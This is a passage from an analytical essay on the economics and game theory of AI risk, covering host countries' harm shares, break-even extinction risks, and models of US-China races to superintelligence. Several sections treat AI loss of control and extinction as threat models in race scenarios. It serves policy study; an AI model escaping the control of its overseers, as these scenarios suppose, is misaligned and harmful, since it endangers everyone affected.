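| Host's share of world population | 4% | 4% |
| Harm share, everyone counting equally | 5% | 1% |
| Harm share in dollars | 31% | 8% |
| Host's preferred speed as a multiple of the global optimum (a = 0.4, in dollars) | 1.3 | 5.2 |

The one-quarter figure is an assumption, and the second scenario counts only deaths, though a pandemic would also cut trade and production. If lost output made up half of the total harm in dollars and fell on countries in proportion to the size of their economies, the host's share of the harm would be about 16%, and its preferred speed would be about 2.4 times the global optimum.

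A host that faced only the first danger would be nearly as careful as the world needs, while one that faced only the second would take far too much risk. A host facing both might therefore guard payment systems well but spend too little on preventing engineered pandemics. Protecting its own residents from a pandemic would further weaken its incentive to prevent one, because each improvement in its border controls or vaccines lowers h. Vaccines would still be worthwhile because they save lives, and they could protect foreigners too if the host shared them.

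### The ability to recover

A country's loss depends on how long the damage lasts as well as its initial severity. Suppose the host produces a quarter of world output, and a cyberattack cuts its output by 10% and output elsewhere by 6%. The host then bears 36% of the loss in the first year. But if it recovers after two years and other countries recover after eight, its share of the total loss is only 12%. A government that estimated h from first-year losses alone would greatly overestimate it.

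Rich countries can usually borrow cheaply, and they have more engineers to rebuild systems, more spare equipment and better developed insurance markets. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* warns that relying on private insurance could leave victims uncompensated in countries where insurance markets are weak. Lloyd's expects the world to recover from the payments attack by the third year, but says the speed will vary with each country's exposure, infrastructure and protection.

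COVID-19, however, offers evidence against assuming that a rich host always recovers first. WHO's *World health statistics 2026* (2026) finds that by 2023 many lower-income regions had regained or passed their pre-pandemic life expectancy, while many higher-income countries had not. The Americas were the hardest hit. Younger populations and health gains already under way may have helped poorer regions, so this doesn't show that they coped better with the pandemic itself.

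### Are hosts the most exposed?

One objection to the argument is that a host country adopts AI first and most deeply, so it would suffer most when AI fails. If this raised h to the level of a, the gap between the national and global optima would disappear. Lloyd's figures partly support this objection, since the United States' share of the losses in a digital disaster is larger than its share of world output.

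But as noted earlier, people in some non-host states were using Claude more than Americans were in 2025. A small, highly digital state can therefore depend on frontier AI as much as the host does while having less control over it. The host may also get warnings, repairs and early access before anyone else.

If American hospitals and banks use AI more than foreign ones, the United States gets a larger share of both the benefit and the harm. Suppose adoption raised the host's share of the harm, h, from 0.2 to 0.3 and its share of the gains, a, from 0.4 to 0.5. The ratio of a to h would fall from 2 to about 1.7, so the host would become more careful but would still go too fast.

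The objection is strongest for a cyberattack or a loss of control centred on American data centres, where the host's harm share, h, could plausibly reach 0.4. It is weak for a pandemic, because a disease designed with AI can infect people who have never used AI. If the host also wants a lead over its rivals, h must be even larger to hold it back. With the strategic gain from the earlier worked example, equivalent to adding 0.2 to the captured share, h would have to reach 0.6.

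## Why extinction would be a large loss even to one country counted alone

In an extinction, each country's share of the deaths equals its share of the world's population. The harm share, h, for the United States is therefore about 4%, far below its likely share of the gains. But 4% of humanity is about 342 million people, and a government that cared about nobody else would still have good reason to protect them.

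### The loss to Americans

US agencies weigh safety measures using the value of a statistical life, the dollar amount that a cost-benefit analysis assigns to preventing one expected death. In the Environmental Protection Agency's example, 100,000 people surveyed would pay an average of $100 each to lower their risk of dying by 1 in 100,000, so together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026) gives the health department's central value as $14.1 million, with a low value of $6.6 million and a high value of $21.5 million. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now uses almost the same figure, $14.2 million.

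The country had 341.8 million residents in July 2025, according to the National Association of Home Builders' *U.S. Population Growth Slows in 2025* (2026). At $14.1 million per life, losing all of them would be a loss of about $4,800 trillion. Cutting extinction risk by a tenth of a percentage point is therefore worth about $4.8 trillion to Americans alone, or $14,100 per person. The total is about 17 times what private investors put into American AI in 2025. Using the department's low value per life, the same cut is still worth $2.3 trillion.

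### Break-even risks

Suppose an AI project would bring the world $100 trillion, half of it to Americans. The project's break-even risk is the probability of extinction at which the expected loss equals the gain.

- Counting only Americans, the gain is $50 trillion and the possible loss $4,800 trillion, so the project is worth doing up to a risk of about 1.04%.
- Counting all 8.2 billion people at the same value per life, the gain is $100 trillion and the possible loss about $116,000 trillion, so the limit is about 0.09%.

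The externality changes whether the project is worthwhile only if the risk is between 0.09% and 1.04%. Below that range the project is worthwhile in both calculations, and above it in neither. At 5%, the typical median forecast for extinction cited earlier, Americans would expect to lose $241 trillion to gain $50 trillion, so even a government that gave foreigners no weight would refuse.

Both limits rise in proportion to the gain, so the range between them widens:

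| Gain to the world | Gain to Americans | Break-even risk, Americans only | Break-even risk, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 trillion | $5 trillion | 0.10% | 0.009% |
| $100 trillion | $50 trillion | 1.04% | 0.09% |
| $1,000 trillion | $500 trillion | 10.4% | 0.86% |

These figures treat the gain as certain. Subtracting the gain that extinction would destroy lowers the 10.4% to 9.4% and hardly changes the rest.

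With the largest gain, a 5% risk falls inside the range, and the externality matters a great deal. A gain that large is conceivable. If AI permanently raised world output, now roughly $115 trillion a year, by a third, the increase would be worth about $1,000 trillion at a discount rate of 4%. The argument that the risk of extinction gives every state enough reason to be cautious is therefore weakest for a government that expects AI to make its people enormously rich. But if the value of a statistical life rises in proportion to income, as the health department assumes, a country that had already grown rich from AI would accept less risk for each further dollar.

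The two limits differ because the gain per head differs. In the $100 trillion project, each American gains about $146,000, while the average person in the world gains about $12,200. The first figure is 12 times the second, just as the 1.04% limit is 12 times the 0.09% limit. When h is the population share, a/h is the host's gain per head relative to the world average. As in the basic model, the country's size does not affect the limit, so a state of five million people with the same gain per head and the same value per life would also stop at 1.04%.

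The factor of 12 is too high because it mixes units, as the comparison of pandemic deaths with dollar gains did. If foreign lives count in proportion to income, the global limit rises to 0.54%. If all lives count equally and each dollar gained abroad counts eight times as much, the global limit is 0.39%. With consistent weights, the American limit is only two or three times the global one.

A break-even test determines only whether a project is worth pursuing. In the basic model, where the government also chose its pace, a larger possible harm slowed the host down, but it still went a/h times as fast as the global optimum. A country that counts only its own loss from extinction can therefore reject the most dangerous projects, but the externality still affects its decisions about pace and safety spending.

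### What a government should pay

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply the same official values to a package of safety measures. They consider catastrophes in which nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or AI kills at least five billion people. The philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the three dangers combine to a 17% risk over the next century, or about 1.85% over a decade. This gives an average American about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

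Their package includes prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, measures to prevent nuclear war, and AI safety research. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. They then calculate the benefit to Americans:

1. The catastrophe would kill at least five of fewer than nine billion people, so the package lowers each American's risk of death by at least 0.055 points.
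2. Among 330 million Americans, this saves 181,500 lives on average.
3. At $7 million per life, near the bottom of the official range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the whole benefit arrives only after ten years, discounting at 7% a year reduces it to $646 billion.

The package passes on these cautious assumptions. With the assumptions Shulman and Thornley consider more reasonable, the benefit is over 20 times the cost.

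The weak point is the assumed 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk, which is a judgement rather than a measured effect. Shulman and Thornley defend it as a low bar, since the package would have to prevent a catastrophe in only one of every 1,000 worlds that fit our evidence. On their cautious figures, a reduction of 0.062 points would cover the cost. Most of the money goes to preventing pandemics and at most $10 billion to AI safety and governance, so the result supports spending on AI only indirectly. But the AI part would pay for itself if it lowered the risk by 0.0015 points, about one chance in 65,000.

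Shulman and Thornley also give an example in which the benefit to other countries determines whether a measure is worth its cost. A measure that cost $1 trillion and lowered the risk by 0.1 percentage points would be too expensive for the United States alone, at least on their cautious figures, but worthwhile for a group of countries that shared the cost.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, looks for the best level of spending on AI risk alone, assuming that AI arrives in any case. One representative person divides income between consumption and safety. The best share for safety, s, satisfies

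s/(1 − s) = η × δ × V

where η is the percentage fall in risk from a 1% rise in safety spending, δ is the risk of extinction, and V is the value of the person's remaining life divided by a year's consumption. With η at 0.01, δ at 1% and V at 180, the right-hand side is 1.8%, so the person spends a little under 2% of income on safety.

In the full model, η is not fixed, because spending brings diminishing returns. In the baseline, the risk over the next decade is 1%, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending one year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which leaves a risk of 0.67%. If spending could remove at most a fifth of the risk, the best share would be 5.9%.

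Since nobody knows the right inputs, Jones ran ten million simulations with different ones. The best amount to spend on safety averaged 8.1% of GDP, and it was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs. But in a third of them it was zero, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. For example, with a risk of 0.1% and the other inputs at their baselines, the first dollar spent on safety would buy less than a dollar's worth of protection.

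Jones compares this with COVID-19, when Americans facing a mortality risk of around 0.3% gave up nearly 4% of GDP, though he does not claim that 4% was the right amount. His result is roughly what Americans might pay for their own sake alone, because he uses American incomes and values of life and leaves out future generations.

Jones's figure of 8.1% of GDP would come to well over $2 trillion a year for the United States, compared with $40 billion a year for Shulman and Thornley's package. The figures differ so much partly because Shulman and Thornley ask whether one package is worth its price, while Jones keeps spending until another dollar stops paying for itself. His figure depends on whether spending trillions of dollars could keep increasing safety, and there is no evidence on that. Jones told Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, that he could not say exactly what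 the right number was.

### When the gains include lives

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, reaches a very different conclusion about acceptable risk by counting lives on both sides. The people now alive have about 40 years left on average. If a superintelligent AI developed medicine that kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Building it immediately, instead of never, raises average remaining life as long as

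(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

where p is the chance that it kills everyone at once. The break-even risk is 97%. If the medicine added only 20 years, it would be 33%.

Gains of this kind also narrow the gap between the national and global calculations if the medicine reaches everyone. Suppose that, besides its $100 trillion, the earlier project lowered every person's risk of dying in the next decade by one percentage point. This would prevent about one in six of the American deaths that Shulman and Thornley expect from other causes. Both break-even risks would rise by one point, because each death prevented offsets a death caused. The American limit would then be 2.04% and the global limit 1.09%, so the American limit would be less than twice the global one instead of 12 times.

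If only the host's residents got the medicine, the gap would widen again. Bostrom mentions that citizens of the leading country might benefit more than others, but leaves this out. In his simple comparison, if only Americans received the 1,400 years, their limit would still be 97%, while the world's limit would fall to about 59%. Other countries would gain nothing at any level of risk.

Most of Bostrom's paper asks how long to wait while researchers make the system safer, since the choice is rarely between launching now and never launching. In the simplest version, people have a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year until the launch. If the launch carries a 20% risk of extinction, waiting another year is worthwhile only if it cuts that risk by about two percentage points. The best delay is usually a few years at most. It gets longer if people discount future years, because the centuries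 of extra life then count for less. In many later versions, the best course is to develop the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it, because researchers can learn most from the finished system. Bostrom also lists ways a badly run pause could backfire, such as driving development into secret military programmes.

The 2.5% figure overstates the harm of waiting. Bostrom also cites 170,000 deaths a day, which is about 0.8% of the world's population a year. Both figures are compatible with an average of 40 years left to live, because most people alive today will die decades from now rather than at a steady rate. At 0.8%, the extra year would be worthwhile if it cut the risk by only about 0.6 percentage points.

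Critics object to the whole approach. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as a case for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in the present circumstances. On the forum LessWrong, one commenter complained that the paper's calculation assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems. Bostrom replied that he was working out what one moral view implies and would not endorse that view all things considered.

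In Bostrom's argument, extinction would still be a large loss to a country, but AI could lengthen lives so much that a government could accept a high risk of extinction for its own citizens' sake. If he is right about the size of this benefit, and people elsewhere share in it, a host country that takes such risks may be acting as the world's present inhabitants would want. The case for caution therefore depends partly on doubting that AI would lengthen lives so much, or on giving weight to people not yet born.

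### Objections to the calculation

One objection is that values per life do not apply to whole populations. The EPA warns that the value of a statistical life does not show what any person or group would pay to prevent a certain death. Americans could never pay the $4,800 trillion, which is about 165 years of American output. The figure is useful only for pricing small changes in risk, and even that may go beyond the evidence. Agencies often start from what people would pay to cut their risk of death by 1 in 10,000, which is $1,410 at $14.1 million per life. At the same rate, a cut of a full percentage point would cost $141,000, which is more than a year's output per person, and few people could pay that much. Jones's model accounts for this by making each dollar more valuable as people have fewer left to spend.

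But accepting a new risk is different from paying to remove one. Someone might take $1,410 to run a 1 in 10,000 chance of death and still refuse a thousand times as much to run a 1 in 10 chance. No sum would compensate for certain death. The break-even risk of 10.4% in the table is therefore probably too high. Shulman and Thornley add that preventing a death in a catastrophe may deserve a higher value than preventing one on the road, just as regulators have recommended a higher value for cancer deaths. The scaling objection makes all the sums less precise, but even if the right value of preventing a death were a tenth of the official one, reducing extinction risk by 0.1 percentage points would still be worth $480 billion to Americans.

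The calculation also leaves out future generations. Including them would make extinction a larger loss for each country as well as for the world. In Jones's model, counting future people equal in number to the present population raises the best level of spending from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP. Shulman and Thornley still advise against basing government policy on the value of all possible future people, because it could justify extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would not accept them. They calculate that about 80% of the American life-years their package would save belong to people already alive, so the package passes a cost-benefit test without counting people not yet born.

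Leaving out future people matters more for Bostrom's conclusions about timing. He notes that his earlier work, which counted future people, could justify even very long delays if the delays made extinction less likely. The forum post *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that humanity could rationally accept risks of a few percent, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept higher risks.

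Disagreement about the probability of extinction affects the decision more than ignoring foreigners does. An official who puts the risk at 0.05% and one who puts it at 5% differ by a factor of 100, whereas ignoring foreigners raises the break-even risk by a factor of at most 12 in the worked example. The first official would approve the $100 trillion project after counting everyone in the world, and the second would reject it even if only Americans counted. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that AI researchers' answers in an earlier survey changed implausibly with the wording. Errors may also favor deployment, because when several parties can deploy a dangerous system, the one that most underestimates the danger is the most likely to do so.

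Finally, leaders may not care about losses that come after they leave office. If a president counts only the next four years, and a quarter of the project's gains but only a tenth of its risk arrive in that time, the break-even risk for Americans rises from 1.04% to 2.6%. Extinction would kill the president too, but that gives little reason for caution if the danger seems decades away. Bostrom points out that old people have less to lose from an early launch, and leaders are often old.

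### What could explain neglect

A government might accept too much extinction risk for several reasons, which we can separate by asking whether a single world government would make the same mistake.

| Cause | What goes wrong | Would a world government do the same? | What could correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Externality | The government ignores losses abroad | No | Payments from other countries, or shared costs |
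| Disbelief | It puts the probability too low | Yes | Better evidence of danger |
| Short horizons | Its leaders ignore losses after their term | Yes | Rules that later leaders cannot easily undo |
| Rivalry | It fears that a rival will go ahead or win | No | Limits that bind both sides |

If the true risk of extinction is 5% and the gain to the world is $100 trillion, a government that goes ahead is failing its own residents. Indifference to foreigners cannot explain that, so disbelief, short horizons or rivalry must account for much of the neglect. At a risk of 0.5%, indifference to foreigners could explain all of the neglect. If the risk is below 0.09%, going ahead is not neglect.

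Pandemic policy is a useful test of why governments neglect catastrophic risks, because the danger is familiar and much of the benefit of preparing stays at home. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. At that figure, lowering the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year to Americans, more than the projected cost of the pandemic measures in their package. They conclude that the country seriously underspends on preventing catastrophes. The fact that other countries share the benefits cannot be the main reason, since the gain to Americans alone would cover the cost. Disbelief in the danger is also a less plausible explanation than it is for AI, because a pandemic has just happened. Short political horizons fit better, since voters seldom reward a leader for a disaster that did not occur.

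Governments do not always use the monetary values they have set for preventing a death. Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* criticises the agency for no longer putting a money value on the benefits of its air pollution rules. An agency that leaves out the benefits of preventing deaths can neglect its own residents even if it counts no one else.

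Rivalry can lead a government to neglect extinction risk even if it believes the danger is real and cares about the distant future. It may reason that slowing down would remove only its own contribution to the risk, and that a rival would go on creating the rest. The $4.8 trillion value of cutting the risk by a tenth of a percentage point applies only if restraint lowers the total risk by that much.

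## Whether a shared catastrophe restrains rivals

Two models of a race between two states give opposite results on whether the danger of a shared catastrophe makes rivals hold back. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a larger catastrophe does not delay deployment, whereas in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a large enough catastrophe makes both sides pause.

### A loss that cancels out

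The preemption model compares what a state gets by deploying AGI first with what it gets if its rival does so. As before, deployment costs I, the system is safe with probability π, and each state loses D if it is unsafe. A safe system is worth V, of which the follower receives a share S. The expected payoffs are:

Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss, (1 − π)D, is the same for both, because an unsafe system harms both states no matter who deploys it. A state deciding whether to go first looks at the difference between the two payoffs, and the loss drops out of that difference. Leading is better once V exceeds:

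I / ((1 − 2S)π)

For a state without a rival, which compares deploying with doing nothing, the threshold is:

(I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π)

Suppose the winner takes everything (S = 0), the system has a 60% chance of being safe, deployment costs 1 and each state loses 100 in a catastrophe. Rivals deploy once the prize exceeds 1.67, even though the expected gain from deploying is positive only above 68.3. The paper calls the range in between the "suicide region". With a prize of 30, the leader expects to lose 23 and the follower 40. Each state would rather lead than follow, although both would be better off if neither deployed.

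Doubling D to 200 raises the second threshold to 135 and leaves the first at 1.67, so a worse catastrophe widens the range in which rivals deploy at a loss. The paper assumes that both states would lose the same amount, but D would cancel out even if one stood to lose far more, because each state's own loss appears on both sides of its comparison. The harm share, h, alone limited the host's speed in the basic model, but here it has no effect on when rivals deploy.

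Nuclear deterrence works differently because a state that refrains from striking first can expect to survive. In the paper's nuclear version, π is the chance that a first strike succeeds, and waiting is worth zero instead of −(1 − π)D. With the same numbers, a first strike becomes attractive only above a threshold of 68.3, which rises with D.

The paper infers that a limited AI disaster, a "warning shot", would not slow the race by itself, even if it convinced both governments that a larger one would be terrible. It might also make them doubt that their systems are safe, but this doubt would change little. If π fell from 60% to 20%, the threshold above which rivals deploy would rise from 1.67 to 5, still far below the 405 above which deploying would be worthwhile.

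### A pause that lowers the risk

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* gives two states a choice between racing to superintelligence and pausing. The choice depends on five quantities:

- C is the cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1.
- W is the winner's advantage. A safe loss is worth 1 − W, so the loser gets nothing if W is 1.
- s is the safety level, which is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races. If a racing state wins, it causes a catastrophe with probability 15%.
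- Δ is the capability gap between the frontrunner and the laggard.
- σ is technological uncertainty. The higher it is, the less a given advantage affects who wins.

A state that pauses in this model takes full precautions but can still win. If the two states are equally capable, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the state that races beats the one that pauses 82% of the time.

If its rival pauses, a state that also pauses has a 50% chance of winning safely. Racing would raise that chance by 19.5 percentage points, to 69.5%, but create a 12.26% chance of catastrophe. Pausing is therefore better if C, the harm of a catastrophe relative to the value of a safe win, exceeds about 1.6 (19.5/12.26).

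A pause is much harder to justify if the rival races. If the state races too, it has a 42.5% chance of a safe win and faces a 15% chance of catastrophe. If it pauses, its chance of a safe win falls to 18.2%, but the risk of catastrophe falls only to 12.26%, because the racing rival will probably win. Pausing therefore lowers the state's chance of a safe win by 24.3 percentage points and the risk of catastrophe by 2.74 points, which is worthwhile only if C exceeds about 8.9.

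The general formulas use B = (1 − s)/σ for the boost from racing and P for a state's chance of winning when both sides choose the same policy. A state pauses alongside a pausing rival if:

C > W(1 − e^(−B))(1 − P)/(1 − s) − 1

It pauses even against a racing rival if:

C > sW(e^B − 1)(1 − P)/(1 − s) − 1

These thresholds define four "worlds". In Preemption, both states race. In Trust, mutual racing and mutual pausing are both stable, so the outcome depends on what each state expects the other to do. In Safe Harmony, mutual pausing is the only stable outcome. In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses while the laggard races to overtake it.

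With equal states, C below 1.6 gives Preemption, C between 1.6 and 8.9 gives Trust, and C above 8.9 gives Safe Harmony. Subversion requires a gap in capability. The table shows how the thresholds for C move, with W at 1 and σ at 0.1 unless stated otherwise:

| State | Pauses if its rival pauses | Pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to its rival | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Equal, with a smaller winner's advantage (W = 0.7) | 0.8 | 5.9 |
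| Equal, with more uncertainty (σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Frontrunner, 0.2 ahead | Any C | 1.4 |
| Laggard, 0.2 behind | 3.6 | 16.4 |

With a gap of 0.2, Subversion occurs when C is between 1.4 and 3.6. The laggard races while the frontrunner pauses, which raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12% to 38%. When C is above 3.6, both states pause, and neither has to trust the other because the frontrunner would pause anyway.

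C depends on how bad it is to lose the race. The earlier estimate puts the cost of every American dying at about $4,800 trillion. For the United States, C would then exceed 8.9 if winning the race were worth less than about $540 trillion more than losing it, which is nearly five years of world output. But the paper's 15% risk also covers disasters short of extinction, for which C would be lower. A government that considers defeat as bad as extinction has a C of 0 and always races against an equal rival.

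The paper describes σ as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, but in its formulas one side always wins, and σ affects only which side wins. The quantity s determines both how dangerous racing is and how much speed it gains, although the two need not be linked.

### What happens if one side holds back

The two models disagree because they make different assumptions about how one side's restraint affects the total risk. Let q₁ be the total chance of catastrophe if a state deploys first and q₂ the chance if it holds back. When the winner takes everything, deploying first is better if:

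πV − I > (q₁ − q₂)D

The preemption model sets q₁ and q₂ equal, at 40% in the example, so D has no effect. If one state waits, its rival creates the same risk. In the moratorium model, pausing lowers the risk from 15% to 12.26% if the rival races, and from 12.26% to zero if the rival also pauses.

A small change to the preemption example makes the first state's decision depend on D again. In that model, the chance that a system is safe rises with the time spent on safety research. Suppose that a rival under less pressure took 50% longer before deploying. Its chance of causing a catastrophe would fall from 40% to 25%. The first state would then wait unless the prize exceeded 26, instead of 1.67, and doubling D would raise the threshold to 51.

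*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives an example in which restraint lowers the risk of extinction but a state still builds superintelligence. The United States expects a 10% chance of losing control if it builds. If it holds back, it expects a 20% chance that China builds superintelligence and then either loses control or gains a decisive military advantage. The United States regards a Chinese advantage as being as bad as a loss of control, so it chooses the 10% risk and builds.

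If the Chinese system also had a 10% chance of escaping control, American restraint would cut the risk of extinction from 10% to 2%. Leaving aside any benefit from winning, the United States would hold back if it thought extinction more than 2.25 times as bad as Chinese dominance. If an agreement reduced the chance of a Chinese superintelligence to less than 10%, the United States would hold back even if it thought the two outcomes equally bad.

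### Prisoner's dilemma or trust game

Game theorists distinguish two situations in which rivals can end up in a race that neither wants. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both held back. In a trust game, also called a stag hunt, each side prefers to hold back if the other does, but to race if the other races. The name "stag hunt" comes from an example in which two hunters can catch a stag together but only a hare alone, so a hunter who doubts the other's commitment goes after the hare.

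*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) shows how the size of a catastrophe can turn one game into the other. Two countries choose between baseline and accelerated development of AGI. The first to build it receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. If only one accelerates, the slower country still has a chance x of being first. If either accelerates, both bear an expected loss c.

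The game is a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c, and a trust game if it is smaller. Suppose that A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.2, so that the dividing line is 24. A country's payoffs are then:

| Choices | c = 10 | c = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Both stay at baseline | 60 | 60 |
| It accelerates alone | 74 | 44 |
| Its rival accelerates alone | 26 | −4 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 20 |

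With the smaller catastrophe, accelerating is better whatever the rival does. With the larger one, accelerating alone yields 44, less than the 60 from mutual restraint. But against a rival that accelerates, accelerating is better by 24 in both columns, because c cancels, as D does in the preemption model.

A larger c still lowers the confidence that each side needs in the other. In this example, holding back is better if the chance that the rival holds back exceeds 24/c. That threshold is 60% when c is 40 and 10% when c is 240. When c is 10, no degree of confidence is enough.

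The preemption model contains the same two games if each state can also expect its rival to hold back. In the example with D at 100, a prize between 1.67 and 68.3 gives a trust game, because a state would deploy at a loss only if it expected its rival to deploy. A prize between 68.3 and 135 gives a prisoner's dilemma, but doubling D turns that range into a trust game too. In this model, a worse catastrophe therefore makes mutual restraint stable in more cases, though it never makes it worthwhile to hold back alone.

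*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* responds that Abraham and colleagues model the time before a race begins, when each side can still choose to cooperate. Once the race is under way, the paper treats the rival's acceleration as given. In effect, it assumes that the rival has no chance of holding back, which is the belief an agreement would try to change.

Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust game, in which each state would choose not to build superintelligence if it believed the other would not. They accept the usual premises for racing, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first, but argue that these same premises make the race extremely dangerous. Their payoff table doesn't match a trust game, because it makes holding back the better choice even against a rival that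 races.

Katzke and Futerman's case is stronger for some dangers than for others. Loss of control would harm both sides whoever caused it, so a state that expects its rival to go ahead may see little reason to hold back. But a rival that fears permanent defeat might attack the leader's data centres before the project is finished, and a state can avoid that danger by not having such a project. Katzke and Futerman also warn that whoever controls a superintelligence could overthrow democracy at home. That would mainly harm the winner, which gives it a reason to hold back even if its rival didn't.

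Others disagree about which game best describes AI development. *The Tragedy of Productivity* treats it as a dilemma in which racing is always better for each actor, while the forum post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* disputes that view. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that adding cumulative existential and systemic risks to a game of this kind could create conditions for cooperation. The thresholds above suggest that no single game fits every case, because the incentives depend on the prize, the danger and the harm from losing the race.

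### Firms that pace each other

The models so far mostly treat the race as a single decision. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms adjust their speed continuously and respond to each other. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate g, below the firms' top speed of 1. When the more capable firm gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The firms can race at full speed or "pace", which means that once their capabilities are level with safety, they keep them level.

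A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger of racing as a constant rate, the effective hazard, and find three cases:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and lasting pacing is not.
- Between that value and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and unconditional racing is not.

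With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the dividing lines are 0.5 and 1. If safety research were faster (g = 0.8), they would fall to 0.2 and 0.4. Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain because firms that match the pace of safety research give up less growth.

In the third case, a firm can benefit from holding back alone because the leading firm determines the risk to both. If the leader slows down, the total danger falls until its rival catches up. Restraint by the laggard does not reduce the danger while the leader stays ahead. The preemption model leaves out this difference because in it a rival can take the leader's place at once.

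In the middle case, a firm's choice depends on what it expects to happen after its rival catches up. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader considers slowing down while its rival races. If it expects the race to resume once they are level, slowing down is worth 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit and racing throughout is worth 0.3448, so it races, though the difference is only about 1.5%. If it expects the rival to slow down too once they are level, slowing down is the better choice.

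Secrecy makes pacing harder. If a firm's internal models stay hidden for six months and the safe pace is half of top speed, the firm can cheat and build a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival responds. Pacing survives any delay if the hazard is high enough, but in the middle range of hazard it survives only if the delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators who track internal research could shorten the delay.

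The firms in this model care only about profits. A government also cares about its residents' lives, which should make pacing easier to sustain, but it may value a military lead more than a firm values market share. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to competition between the United States and China, though they do not model it.

### How well the assumptions fit 2026

The United States and China are already competing, as in the preemption model, but neither has reached the model's final decision. Both can still change speed and respond to each other, so the models with repeated choices fit the present better. The preemption model may fit better if one side comes close to a decisive system.

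Abraham and colleagues' repeated version shows why cooperation could get harder as AGI approaches. In each round, either AGI arrives or the countries collect interim returns from ordinary AI. In the example with c at 10, suppose AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round and neither country punishes the other for accelerating. Mutual restraint is then stable only if it earns each country at least 1.6 more per round in interim returns than accelerating alone would. If the chance of arrival is 50%, it must earn each country at least 14 more per round.

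The leading Chinese models also trail the American ones by months. In the moratorium model, a large lead makes the frontrunner more willing to pause and the laggard less willing. This contradicts the common claim that the United States cannot slow down because China is behind it. However, nobody knows how to convert months into the model's Δ, and a lead that seems large to Chinese officials may seem precarious to American officials.

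How likely a rival is to respond to restraint depends partly on what each side can see. Katzke and Futerman think a state could not keep a superintelligence project secret because it would need so much energy, equipment and staff. But a rival may know that a project exists without knowing how capable its models are. Even a friendly government may see little, as when OpenAI took a month to tell Australia about the Medicare breach.

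Monitoring can reduce the pressure to race while a rival is far from a decisive system. When the rival is close, monitoring could have the opposite effect, according to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, because a laggard that sees its rival about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system first. The paper therefore recommends pairing verification with a promise to share the gains, so that losing is less frightening.

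Both of the opposed models also end when the first system wins, whereas in 2026 several developers deploy powerful systems side by side. If every developer's systems are dangerous, one side's restraint removes a separate source of risk. Suppose two systems each have an independent 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is about 28% with both and 15% with only one, so if one side holds back alone, it removes nearly half of the risk. That is a cut of about 13 percentage points, compared with 2.74 in the moratorium model.

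Fudenberg and Koh note that Amodei called in September 2026 for slowing AI development so that safety research could catch up, and that Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support. In a trust game, such statements can help if they make each side trust the others more. But all four run American or British-based laboratories, so their support is weak evidence of what China would do.

### Domestic politics, unequal beliefs and more players

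The models treat a state as a single actor, but *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* points out that an American government also has to win elections every four years. Short terms make it harder for a government to plan ahead and make its promises less credible. Suppose China needed to be 60% confident of American restraint. If it gave the current president an 80% chance of keeping an agreement and the next a 70% chance of continuing it, it would be only 56% confident that both would do so.

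Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries agree on the danger. If one instead believes c is 40 and the other believes it is 10, the second accelerates whatever the first does. Knowing this, the first accelerates too, since it expects a payoff of 20 from racing and −4 from holding back. Evidence of danger may therefore change neither country's choice unless both governments accept it. A government that believes its own developers are safer than its rival's has a further reason to go first.

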